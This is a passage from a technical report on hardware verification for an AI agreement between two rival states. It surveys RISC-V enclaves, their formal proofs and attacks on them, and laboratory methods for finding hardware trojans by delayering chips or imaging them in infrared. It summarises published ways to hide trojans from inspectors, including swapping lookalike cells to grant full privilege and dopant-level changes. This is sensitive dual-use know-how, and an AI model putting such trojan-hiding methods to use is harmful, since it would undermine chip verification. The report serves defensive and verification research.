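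The monitor enforces this through physical memory protection (PMP), a standard RISC-V feature. Each processor core has a numbered list of up to 16 entries. Every entry covers a range of memory and sets whether less privileged software may read, write or execute there. Write Rᵢ for the range of entry i. When software tries to use address a, the hardware applies the permissions of entry k, where

k = min { i : a ∈ Rᵢ }

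Lower-numbered entries override higher-numbered ones, and the hardware refuses any access that no entry covers. At start-up, the monitor uses the first entry to block access to its own memory and the last to give the operating system access to all other memory.

To create an enclave, the operating system picks a free block of memory, loads the program into it and calls the monitor to take over. The monitor checks that the block overlaps neither its own memory nor another enclave, then adds an entry that denies every core access to the block. It also checks the page tables, which map the program's addresses to physical memory locations, and rejects any table that maps two addresses to the same location. Finally, it hashes the contents of the block together with their addresses and the enclave's settings, so that A can tell whether B's operating system loaded the right program.

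When the enclave starts, the monitor changes the permissions on the core that runs it:

| Memory | While the operating system runs | While the enclave runs |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own (first entry) | Closed | Closed |
| The enclave's | Closed | Open |
| A buffer for passing messages | Open | Open |
| Everything else (last entry) | Open | Closed |

The other cores have their own lists, so B's operating system cannot read the enclave from another core in the meantime. When the enclave ends, the monitor erases the enclave's memory before releasing the block.

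Attestation takes two signatures. At each reset, the root of trust hashes the monitor, generates a fresh key pair for it and signs both the hash and the new public key with the device's permanent secret. Write D for the device's key, K for the monitor's new key and d for a short piece of data that the enclave supplies. A receives:

certificate = Sign_D( H(monitor) ‖ K )

report = Sign_K( H(enclave) ‖ d )

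A puts its nonce into d, and the enclave can add its own public key. *HPCCFA* (2026), which uses Keystone to monitor running programs, describes the same exchange. Because the monitor is open source, A and B can each compile it and compute the correct H(monitor). B can install a different monitor, but A would then see the wrong hash.

Lee and colleagues simulated the root of trust that all of this depends on with a modified bootloader. They assumed that the manufacturer had installed a key and left key distribution as a separate problem. An OpenTitan block could provide a real root of trust, but somebody would then have to show that it measures the monitor the processor actually runs.

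### The cost of distrusting the building's owner

Keystone adds little delay to computation when it defends only against software attacks. On the 1 GHz FU540, Lee and colleagues measured differences of at most 0.7% on ordinary calculation, excluding the time to create and destroy the enclave. Programs that read and wrote files lost 36 to 41% of their speed. Nine small neural networks, the largest with 36.5 million parameters, ran between 3% faster and 7% slower than outside an enclave.

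B also has physical access and could attach probes to the wires between the processor and its memory chips. Keystone can resist this by keeping the enclave's active data in memory on the processor and encrypting whatever leaves. With one megabyte of such memory and encryption in software, a small hashing program ran at full speed. An encryption benchmark took about 46 times as long as normal, and a sorting benchmark about 270 times. A program that searches for prime numbers had not finished after ten hours. Dedicated encryption circuits would make this much faster, but the FU540 experiments did not use any.

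Even with these protections, Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker does not affect anything inside the chip package and that the PMP circuits have no bugs. They also had no meaningful defence against speculative-execution attacks, which exploit processors that guess which instructions come next and carry them out early. A wrong guess can leave traces of secret data behind. Lee and colleagues advised users to avoid out-of-order cores, which rearrange instructions to save time and are most exposed to such attacks.

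### Sanctum and Penglai

Sanctum came three years before Keystone and protects against a subtler leak. Programs on a processor share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and a spy program can time its own memory accesses to infer what another program has been doing. In *Sanctum*, Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) modified an open RISC-V core called Rocket to give each enclave its own part of the shared cache. Each enclave also keeps its page tables in its own memory, so the operating system cannot see which pages it uses. These changes added a few percent to running time and did not lower the clock speed.

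Costan and colleagues chose an open core because Intel's enclave technology, SGX, relies on unpublished code inside the processor. They argue that nobody but Intel can fully reason about its security. Sanctum replaces that code with a readable monitor. But their threat model covers only software attacks, and they assume the underlying hardware is correct. Keystone later offered optional cache partitioning, which slowed some programs by up to 128%.

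Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed Penglai to serve large numbers of enclaves. Keystone's monitor and operating system use two of a core's 16 PMP entries, so at most 14 remain for all enclaves and their buffers. *COFFER* (Ren, Chen and colleagues) calls PMP unscalable for this reason. Penglai instead guards the page tables themselves, so it can assign memory one page at a time (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Memory Protection in the PENGLAI Enclave*). It also arranges hashes of memory in a tree, with each hash covering several below it, so the processor can detect tampering without checking all of memory.

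The Penglai prototype supported thousands of enclaves at once and up to 512 gigabytes of encrypted, tamper-checked memory. Guarding the page tables slowed memory-intensive programs by about 5%. Penglai therefore comes closest of the three academic designs to what an AI model would need, since the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

### CoVE, an unfinished standard

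Keystone, Sanctum and Penglai are research projects, and chip manufacturers have no obligation to support them. RISC-V International, the association that maintains the instruction set, is writing a standard called the Confidential VM Extension (CoVE). CoVE protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can move existing software into one with few changes.

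*Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a monitor in machine mode divides the computer into isolated domains. A second trusted program manages the protected virtual machines within one of these domains. The design stores permissions in a table in ordinary memory instead of in 16 registers, so the number of protected regions can grow. The same table restricts devices such as network cards, which can otherwise read memory without going through the processor.

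The CoVE standard leaves memory encryption to each manufacturer. This omission is serious for A and B because a conforming chip could still send the weights unencrypted over wires that B's staff can probe. The two states would have to require encryption in a separate agreement and then inspect the chips for it.

Progress has been slow. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) describe version 0.7 of the main specification as a release candidate. Sahita and colleagues hoped the underlying extensions would be ratified in the third quarter of 2025. In December 2025, the CoVE groups were among 13 that had overrun a two-year limit, according to RISC-V International's *2025-12-10 TSC Overflow Meeting* (2025). In July 2026, the technical steering committee gave another year each to CoVE, the memory-table group and CoVE-IO (the companion standard for attached devices), according to RISC-V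 International's *RISC-V Vote Status*.

Hardware support is at an early stage as well. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) reports that no hardware yet existed for some of the extensions CoVE needs. In July 2026, Pathak (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection*, posted firmware for the memory tables, based on version 0.49 of their specification. He had tested it in a software emulator and listed testing with more than one isolated domain as future work. CoVE is therefore a paper design with laboratory prototypes, and a manufacturer building a chip for it today would be working from a draft specification.

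### What the proofs establish

Ordinary operating systems are far too large to prove correct. Costan and colleagues compare Linux, which has over 17 million lines of code, with seL4, a small operating system kernel whose 9,000 lines took 20 person-years to verify. Keystone's monitor adds only 1,600 lines, so its designers consider it small enough to prove correct. But it shares machine mode with start-up code and a cryptographic library, which bring the total to 10,700 lines, and an error in any of this code could expose every enclave.

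The main theorem about Sanctum-style enclaves comes from Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*. They defined an idealised enclave computer and an attacker who controls all its other software, including the operating system. They then proved three properties and had a computer check the proofs:

- **Measurement:** two enclaves with the same hash behave in the same way when they receive the same inputs.
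- **Integrity:** the attacker can influence the enclave only through its inputs.
- **Confidentiality:** the attacker learns nothing about the enclave's secrets except what its outputs reveal.

Party A needs measurement and integrity to believe a score, and Party B needs confidentiality to protect its weights. Subramanyan and colleagues proved that formal models of Sanctum and Intel's SGX behave like the idealised computer, though for SGX they had to assume a weaker attacker.

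A year later, *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used speculative execution to extract attestation keys from real SGX processors. The theorem was still true, but its formal model did not include speculative execution. Intel created this vulnerability by accident, but a hostile manufacturer could deliberately add a mechanism outside the model, and no proof about the model would reveal it.

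In *Sanctorum*, Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues (2018) tried to bring proofs closer to working systems by writing a security monitor for both Sanctum and Keystone that follows a formally verified specification. The monitor still needs trustworthy hardware to provide random numbers, a private key and memory isolation.

IBM's project, Assured Confidential Execution (ACE), aims to verify the monitor's code itself. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga et al., 2023) lists the minimum hardware features the monitor needs and demonstrates the proof method on an example from its code. The proof assumes that the hardware provides these features. ACE also implements CoVE, using software to emulate the hardware that does not exist yet. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) singles ACE out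 among RISC-V designs for its emphasis on verification.

One of the hardware assumptions can also be proved. *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection* (2022) describes how researchers automatically translated Rocket's PMP checker, the circuit that allows or refuses each memory access, into a formal model. They proved that it follows a precise version of the PMP rules, and called this "a first step" towards verifying everything Keystone relies on. The proof was possible because Rocket's source is public, so outsiders could not repeat it for SiFive's closed FU540.

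These results do not yet combine into a proof of a whole system. The theorem concerns an idealised machine, IBM's work concerns a different monitor from Keystone's, and the PMP proof covers one module of one core. Even a complete proof would reach only as far as the RTL, and the silicon would still need physical inspection. For A and B, the proofs are most useful for narrowing the argument about whether the published design works as described. Each side can rerun them on its own computers, and the two sides then only have to agree that the theorem states the property they want.

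### Attacks, and the chips on sale

Researchers have also attacked RISC-V processors directly. In *Replicating and Mitigating Spectre Attacks on an Open Source RISC-V Microarchitecture*, Gonzalez, Korpan and colleagues (2019) successfully carried out speculative-execution attacks on BOOM, an open out-of-order core and one of the four on which Lee and colleagues ran Keystone. Because the RTL was public, Gonzalez's team could also build and test a fix in the hardware.

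Thomas, Hetterich and colleagues (2024), in *RISCVuzz*, ran the same short programs on commercial processors from different makers and compared the results. They found that the C910 and C920 cores from T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba, let any program write to any address in physical memory. The fault, which they named GhostWrite, is in the circuits for vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. The only known remedy is to switch off those instructions, which are the ones a neural network benefits from most.

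The most powerful RISC-V chips on sale have the features that enclave designers warn about. SiFive's HiFive Premier P550 board, released in late 2024, has four out-of-order cores at 1.4 GHz. The Milk-V Pioneer, a workstation board from China, has a Sophgo processor with 64 of the flawed C920 cores at 2 GHz. Important parts of both processors are closed, and neither has CoVE's memory tables. A buyer can run Keystone or ACE on some existing RISC-V hardware, but only as a laboratory experiment on commercial chips, so A and B would still lack a product with an open processor and a finished enclave.

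### Running a large model without an open accelerator

By a rough calculation, an enclave on one FU540-class core would take more than nine days to process 100,000 tokens with a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 billion pairs, which would take eight seconds on a 1 GHz core that completed one pair per cycle. Keystone, as Lee and colleagues described it, could not spread an enclave across several cores. The Nitro prototype of Schnabl and colleagues would need about 15 hours for the same number of tokens, and the unprotected graphics chip they tested would need about eight minutes.

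Loading is slow too. On the FU540, Keystone's unoptimised hashing code took about two million cycles for each page of memory. At four kilobytes a page, hashing 16 gigabytes of weights would take over two hours. Better software and vector instructions would shorten all these times considerably, but frontier models are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B. An open processor core could test a small model or run a few spot checks on a larger one, but it could not fully evaluate the kind of model that A is worried about.

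Existing open accelerator designs are for much smaller jobs. In 2017, Nvidia published the RTL of NVDLA, an accelerator for running neural networks in small devices. Gemmini, from UC Berkeley, generates matrix-multiplication circuits that attach to a Rocket core. Neither design comes with an enclave or competes with a data-centre GPU. RISC-V International's matrix instructions are unfinished, and the group responsible for them received a one-year extension in July 2026.

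Designers have therefore focused on connecting an open processor to a separate accelerator. Ortiz writes in *RISC-V Confidential Computing* that confidential AI needs protection on both the CPU and the GPU. CoVE-IO is meant to let a protected virtual machine check a device's attestation before sending it data. Its developers told the steering committee in December 2025 that they lacked the resources to build a proof of concept. *Composite Enclaves* (2020) takes a related approach, building on Keystone to let an enclave include selected devices as well as processor cores.

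Neither approach makes the accelerator itself open to inspection. A GPU has to hold the weights and test questions unencrypted to run the model, so both sides would still have to trust it. The open processor could only keep the questions secret until the test, calculate the score and sign the result. An open enclave for large models would need an accelerator with public RTL, competitive speed and memory protection of its own, and none of the open designs described here has all three.

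### A common base with contested politics

Organisations from the United States and China already develop RISC-V together, which gives it a political advantage over other instruction sets. Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud had seats on the steering committee in December 2025. Sahita's co-authors included engineers from SiFive, Intel and IBM, and from Alibaba, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. In July 2026 the committee voted 20 to none, with three abstentions, to send SPMP, a new memory-protection extension, to the board for ratification. Penglai's *Getting started* presents an earlier form of SPMP as the Shanghai project's invention.

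This cooperation shows that engineers from rival countries can agree on the text of a security specification, but it has not required them to accept each other's chips.

Governments could also restrict RISC-V. The association moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after foreign members worried about American trade restrictions. In October 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Such a rule could stop engineers in the two countries from designing a processor together, although specifications already published would remain public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo, which makes the Pioneer's processor, on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell it American technology. A and B might therefore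 have to write an exemption into their agreement before their engineers could start work on a shared chip.

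## Laboratory tests of destructive chip inspection

Even if engineers from A and B designed a processor together, a factory would have to make it, and at least one side would distrust that factory. The most direct check is to take some finished chips apart and photograph them. Researchers in Germany and Belgium have tested this on small chips. They found most of the changes they looked for, but also found that a careful attacker could choose changes that their photographs would not reveal.

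### From a packaged chip to a list of gates

A full inspection has to answer two of the five questions: whether the chip matches the layout, and whether the layout implements the RTL.

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware and describes the usual procedure. Laboratory staff open the package, often with acid because most packages are plastic. They cut one chip in two to see the material and thickness of each layer, which helps them choose how to remove it. They then strip a second chip layer by layer, using liquid chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right moment, because going too far permanently damages the next layer.

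After each step they photograph the exposed surface with an SEM, which scans it with a beam of electrons. Each image covers only a small area, so one scan can require up to 1,000 images, according to Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*. Software stitches the overlapping images into a mosaic, then lines up the mosaics of neighbouring layers so that each wire meets the right via, the vertical plug that connects it to the layer below.

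Inspectors who have the layout file can lay the mosaic over it. The file gives the position and type of every standard cell, so software can cut out the part of the mosaic showing each cell and check whether it looks like the listed type. Without the file, the software has to recognise the cells and trace the wires from the images alone to produce a netlist, which inspectors can compare with the RTL.

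### Forty planted differences in four chips

The best-known test of comparing a chip with its layout is reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). The team had both the chips and their layouts because Thorben Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured. Since nobody can build a trojan into a finished chip, Moos edited the layout files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the layout was altered.

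He made ten changes to each chip's layout at random positions. In four, the layout showed a filler cell, which only occupies empty space, where the real chip had a logic cell. This imitated a circuit that a factory had added. In the other six, the layout showed a different functional cell of the same size.

The transistors are at the bottom of the stack, so the searchers reached them from the back of the chip instead of stripping it from the top. They milled and etched away the silicon underneath and photographed the lowest layers. Their software searched for added cells by looking for vias where the layout showed filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference cell of the same label.

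| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

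The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million standard cells, few enough for a person to check by hand. The table's total of 3.4 million cells presumably includes filler cells. Dirt caused some of the problems, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

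These samples are too small to give a reliable detection rate. Finding three of six replaced cells is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even finding all 18 on the three older chips does not rule out a miss rate of up to 15%. Moos also placed his changes at random, whereas an attacker would pick the cells hardest to tell apart. Because the photographs covered only the lowest layers, the test did not measure whether inspectors would notice a rerouted wire higher up.

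The work was quick by the standards of an arms-control inspection. Each chip needed one to two days under the microscope and a few hours of computing, not counting sample preparation. Steffen Becker, who led the university's part of the project, expected better results with a clean room and microscopes designed for photographing chips. Karadağ and colleagues report that skilled staff are scarce and that equipment for sample preparation and imaging costs millions of dollars, which two governments could afford but few universities can.

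The software can compare a chip with its design without the foundry's secret cell drawings. The layouts that the team published with its photographs, as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label. This is enough because the software takes its reference pictures from the chip itself. A foundry might therefore let inspectors from A and B use such a reduced file, although the photographs would still show them what its cells look like.

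If the foundry altered every copy of a cell in the same way, a reference taken from the same chip would contain the alteration too, and all the copies would match it. To catch that, inspectors would need the true drawing of each cell or a chip from a source they already trust.

### Different cells that look alike

Puschner's team suggested two reasons for the misses at 28 nm. The images of that chip were noisy, and its cell library was larger and more complex, with more similar-looking cells. If noise was the main cause, a better microscope would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the published images to find out whether it was. Three of that group, including Moos, had worked on the original test.

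They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright dots in the photographs. For every type they lined up 50 randomly chosen copies and kept the dots that most copies shared, which removed nearly all dust and noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions. Two dots counted as a match if they lay within half the chip's smallest feature spacing of each other. If one cell has a dots, the other has b, and m pairs of dots match, the similarity score is

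S = 2m / (a + b)

For example, if one cell has seven dots, the other has nine, and six pairs match, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means all the dots coincide.

Most cells were easy to tell apart. The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. But the 28 nm library contained five pairs of cells that had different functions but scored 1, and the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries contained one such pair each. At 65 nm the most similar pair scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. Even a noise-free photograph of the vias would not distinguish the pairs that scored 1. A few of these pairs showed slight differences in other structures, but it is unclear whether an inspector could rely on those.

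The researchers also repeated the 2023 test on the same photographs with their own method, which found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original software had missed. So those three misses were due to the software, and catching them did not require a better microscope. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because the new method mistook bright blemishes for vias. This test was also easier than the original, since the team knew the earlier results when it designed the method.

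None of Moos's random changes had swapped two cells that look identical. To test such swaps, Dorschel and colleagues compared each copy of a lookalike cell with the reference for its partner, as if an attacker had exchanged them. The software accepted most of the swaps between identical-looking cells as genuine.

To show that such exchanges could do real damage, they prepared complete layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, in the 65 nm and 28 nm processes and replaced a very small number of cells with lookalikes. In simulation, the altered core treated all software as having the highest privilege, which would let any program read an enclave's memory. The team never manufactured the design, but concluded that inspectors would miss the change because the 2023 photographs already showed what nearly all the cells involved look like.

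This example is easier to detect by running the chip than by looking at it. Anyone who ran a program that tried to exceed its privileges would notice that the core allowed it. A trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would need many more altered cells, each of which an inspector might find.

As a defence, the researchers instructed their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and worsened timing and power by less than 0.05%. The foundry could still insert one of the forbidden cells from its library, but the approved layout would no longer contain a cell that looks the same, so the inserted cell would stand out in a photograph.

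Better microscopes and cleaner samples reduce noise, but they can't distinguish two cells whose visible parts are the same. A and B would therefore have to study the cell library together and agree on a list of forbidden cells before anyone drew the layout. They would need to do this only once per library, and with access to the foundry's files they could compute the scores without photographing a chip. If they waited until the chips arrived, they would have to redesign them or accept that inspection couldn't tell some cells apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect finer processes to have more lookalikes, though their evidence for the trend comes from a single 28 nm library.

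The defence also assumes that the attacker can only swap cells for others from the same library, as a lone employee with access to the files might do. A government that controlled the foundry could order it to draw a new cell that imitates an approved one, or to change the manufacturing process. The researchers consider practical defence impossible against a foundry that is not restricted to swapping cells.

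### Dopant and analog trojans

One such process change is to the dopants, the traces of impurities that give the parts of a transistor their electrical properties. Georg Becker (2013) presented trojans made this way. He noted that inspectors could normally rely on photographs to show only the metal, the polysilicon that forms the transistors' gates, and the outlines of their active areas. A dopant trojan need not alter any of these.

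A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* that the change was visible after all. On a chip made for the experiment, they distinguished the types of dopant with an SEM and with a focused ion beam. They attributed the result to passive voltage contrast, an effect that failure analysts already used, in which regions with different electrical properties appear brighter or darker under the beam.

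Doing this for a whole chip is much harder. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, and concludes that inspectors could afford them for only a few chips. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues still expected dopant-sensitive images of uniform quality across a whole chip to be costly and difficult. A and B might therefore reserve such images for the circuits that hold keys or generate random numbers.

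Researchers have also demonstrated analog trojans, which exploit continuous electrical effects rather than only ones and zeros. These trojans can be extremely small and barely affect a chip's power use, and functional tests are unlikely to trigger them. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *T-TER*, judged it infeasible to inspect every manufactured chip thoroughly enough to find the most advanced analog trojans. But analog trojans add physical parts to the chip, so photographs can in principle show them. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that delayering a limited area might be enough.

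The designer can make that search easier. Trippel and colleagues surround the most sensitive wires with guard wires, so an attacker must cut or move a guard to reach them. An electrical pulse sent along the guard wire should reveal the damage. In their evaluation, their tools added about 1% overhead to the design. But they assume that everyone except the foundry is honest, so A and B would first have to agree that the guards were harmless.

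### From the layout back to the RTL

Photographs that match the layout are of little use if the layout itself contains a trojan. Inspectors with the complete layout file can check it without a microscope. Software reads the shapes in the file, identifies the transistors and connections they form, and compares the result with the netlist. Design houses already run this check on their own layouts before manufacture to catch mistakes. Other software can then test whether the netlist implements the same logic as the RTL.

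Each rival would want to run this check with its own software and would need the drawings inside the cells. The reduced file with outlines and labels would not help, since a cell labelled as an inverter might contain something else. The check also has to account for every shape in the file, because an analog addition might have no counterpart in the netlist. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its RTL among the open research problems for verifying AI agreements.

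If the inspectors have no complete layout, or don't trust the one they have, they must recover the netlist from photographs. Karadağ and colleagues describe how analysts then divide the gates into groups, identify what each group does, and reconstruct the larger computation. When they suspect that a group is an adder, a solver can prove that it gives the same output as a known adder for every possible input. According to Hepp and colleagues, if analysts could identify everything this way, they could formally verify the recovered circuit as designers verify a new one.

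Errors in the images carry over into the netlist. Two wires that merge in a blurred photograph become a short circuit, and a missing via becomes a broken connection. Almost all published methods for analysing netlists assume an error-free netlist, but producing one takes several copies of the same chip, and people still have to correct the software's output. Inspectors from A and B would have an advantage over most reverse engineers, because they would know from the RTL what the circuit should do. Even so, comparing the photographs with the layout file, and the layout file with the RTL, would be much more practical than rebuilding the whole design from images.

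### Time and chips needed for an AI processor

AI processors are far larger than the chips in these experiments and have much smaller features. Microscope time grows quickly with both. Write A for the area of the chip, p for the width of one pixel, τ for the time the beam spends on each pixel and L for the number of layers. Then the scanning time is roughly

T = L × A × τ / p²

At a fixed time per pixel, halving the width of a pixel quadruples the time needed to image a chip. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres. At 100 microseconds a pixel, a single picture of the whole chip takes about eight minutes, but its pixels are over 700 nanometres wide, too coarse to show the transistors. With pixels about 10 nanometres wide, the same chip takes 5,625 pictures and almost 31 days. A shorter time per pixel speeds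 this up but makes the images noisier.

Imaging the 28 nm chip in Puschner's test took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, imaging the lowest layers of an 800-square-millimetre chip once would take almost three and a half years. That is roughly the size of the largest AI processors. Halving the pixel width would raise the time to nearly 14 years. Baker and colleagues cite "up to 100 layers" for modern chips, though the upper wiring layers have larger features and would be faster to image.

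Inspectors can shorten the wait by working in parallel. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer, so that laboratories can photograph all the layers at once. Photographing several copies of each layer would help remove noise. Within a layer, inspectors could use many electron beams, or perhaps cut the chip into pieces. Baker's team points to machines that write lithography masks with 260,000 beams each as a sign that many beams are possible. A hundred ordinary microscopes would cut a wait of three and a half years to less than two weeks. But three copies for each of 100 layers would use up 300 expensive AI processors.

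Spreading the layers over many chips also assumes that all the chips are alike. If the factory altered only one chip in ten, in a way that shows on two layers, an inspector could examine an altered chip and miss the change by photographing one of its other 98 layers. Stripping every layer from a single chip avoids this problem but is much slower.

Another way to save time is to photograph only the security block. Caliptra has about 1.64 million gates, the same order of magnitude as the number of cells in the 28 nm test chip, so photographing it should take at most a few days of microscope time per layer. A finer process would not change this much, because the block would shrink along with the pixels and the number of pixels would stay about the same.

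Trippel and colleagues offer some support for such a limited search. Every controllable trojan they knew of needed a wire that ran to a security-critical wire or directly beside it. Inspectors who followed each critical wire through every layer and checked its immediate surroundings would have a good chance of seeing the trojan's wire, even if the rest of the trojan was elsewhere. For Caliptra, the critical wires would have to include the reset signals and memory paths that lead out into the host chip.

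Such a search could still miss a trojan that sits outside the security block and falsifies the score. To rule this out, inspectors would have to treat the whole computing path as critical, which would expand the area to photograph back towards the full chip.

There is also little published work on features this fine. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that chipmakers introduced around 2012, and none on the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. They warn that public methods cannot properly verify current chips. Companies that analyse failures or patent disputes do take modern chips apart, and intelligence agencies may be well ahead of universities, but neither group publishes much about what it can do.

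This secrecy would be a problem in a joint inspection. Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, only seven came with enough working software and data for them to reproduce the main results. They add that even a government agency often has to take its own contractor's findings on trust. If A announced that its laboratory had found no trojan, B would have little reason to believe it without the photographs and the software. A and B could instead repeat the Bochum experiment on their shared chip. Each side would secretly alter some copies of the layout, and a joint laboratory would try to find every change. This would measure the laboratory's detection rate on the manufacturing process used for that chip, including for changes chosen by a skilled opponent.

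## Inspection methods that leave the chip working

Delayering produces detailed photographs but destroys the chip, so A and B install chips that nobody has looked inside. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, point out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and put a trojan into only part of a batch. The photographs might then come from clean chips while an altered one runs the test. An inspection that left chips working would avoid this problem, because inspectors could examine every chip they meant to use. Researchers have tried infrared light, X-rays, lasers and magnetic fields.

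### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where ordinary camera sensors can still detect some light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses this overlap to photograph chips already soldered to a circuit board. He removes the camera's infrared filter and shines 1,070-nanometre LEDs at the bare back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. The signal is roughly 100 times weaker than in visible light, but a bright lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate.

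*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) had already studied using near-infrared light to check chips from an untrusted foundry. Huang's version is much cheaper than the laser microscopes that laboratories use for this work, one of which costs about a million dollars.

The wavelength limits how much detail the camera can show. The smallest separation that a microscope can resolve is roughly

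d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air NA cannot exceed 1, so at 1,070 nanometres even a perfect lens cannot do better than about 0.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Huang's sharpest picture had pixels 1.13 microns wide, whereas a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 microns tall. The camera therefore cannot show what is inside a gate, but memory blocks, analog circuits and connection pads are large enough to identify and count.

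Huang has since automated the method. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on bunniestudios, his machine photographs a square millimetre in seconds and a whole chip in minutes. On a 130 nm chip, it comes close to a full gate count. On a 22 nm chip, it can rule out extra circuitry of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, which store one bit each. At five seconds per square millimetre, an 800-square-millimetre AI processor would take a little over an hour, compared with years under a single electron microscope. But such a processor's gates are far smaller than a pixel, and Huang expects that a trojan might need hundreds of gates for the camera to reveal it reliably.

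The method is particularly good at finding hidden memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes that respond only after software sends a secret sequence of words, and no practical search of the chip's addresses would find them. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* on bunniestudios, Huang explains that every memory block needs decoders and amplifiers around it, which show up clearly in infrared. Extra columns in an existing block are also visible, but extra rows are harder to see. An attacker who could redraw the memory cells themselves might add a row that the camera misses, though Huang thinks inspectors would probably notice it at 22 nm. He estimates that an attacker could hide only a few dozen bytes from inspection, compared with several kilobytes without it. That is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a 256-bit key, which takes 32 bytes.

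### Adding an electrical test

IRIS shows little of the wiring above the lowest metal layer and cannot detect changes to dopants. Huang proposes combining it with a scan chain, an extra path that connects a chip's registers so that factories can test for defects. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the registers, lets the logic between them run, shifts the result out, and compares it with the expected one.

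A trojan can defeat this test by recognising it and answering from an honest copy of the original logic, but the copy needs gates of its own. Suppose that faking the test takes at least g gates and that up to e extra gates could escape the camera. Inspectors can rule out this kind of trojan if

g > e

At 130 nm, where individual gates are visible, a simple test may be enough. At 22 nm, the test has to be complicated enough that faking it would take dozens of gates. Running it at high speed also forces the attacker to keep the extra gates close together, which makes them easier to notice.

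Huang has not yet found a way to prove how large g is for a given test, so the combination gives high confidence but not certainty. The combination might also catch some of the lookalike cells that defeat an electron microscope, since an inverter and a buffer give opposite outputs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* did not try electrical tests but expected them to have great difficulty detecting well-designed swaps.

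A designer can make this easier by choosing a package that leaves the back of the chip bare and by ordering a mirror polish, because the ridges left by ordinary grinding blur the image. The designer would also have to publish the scan patterns, which manufacturers normally keep secret. Someone could use a working scan chain to read out the chip's secrets, so A and B would need to run the test before provisioning and then disable the chain permanently. Huang has in mind a small key-storage chip, for which a 22 or 28 nm process is fast enough. An AI accelerator made in such a process would be far behind its competitors.

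### The Baochip

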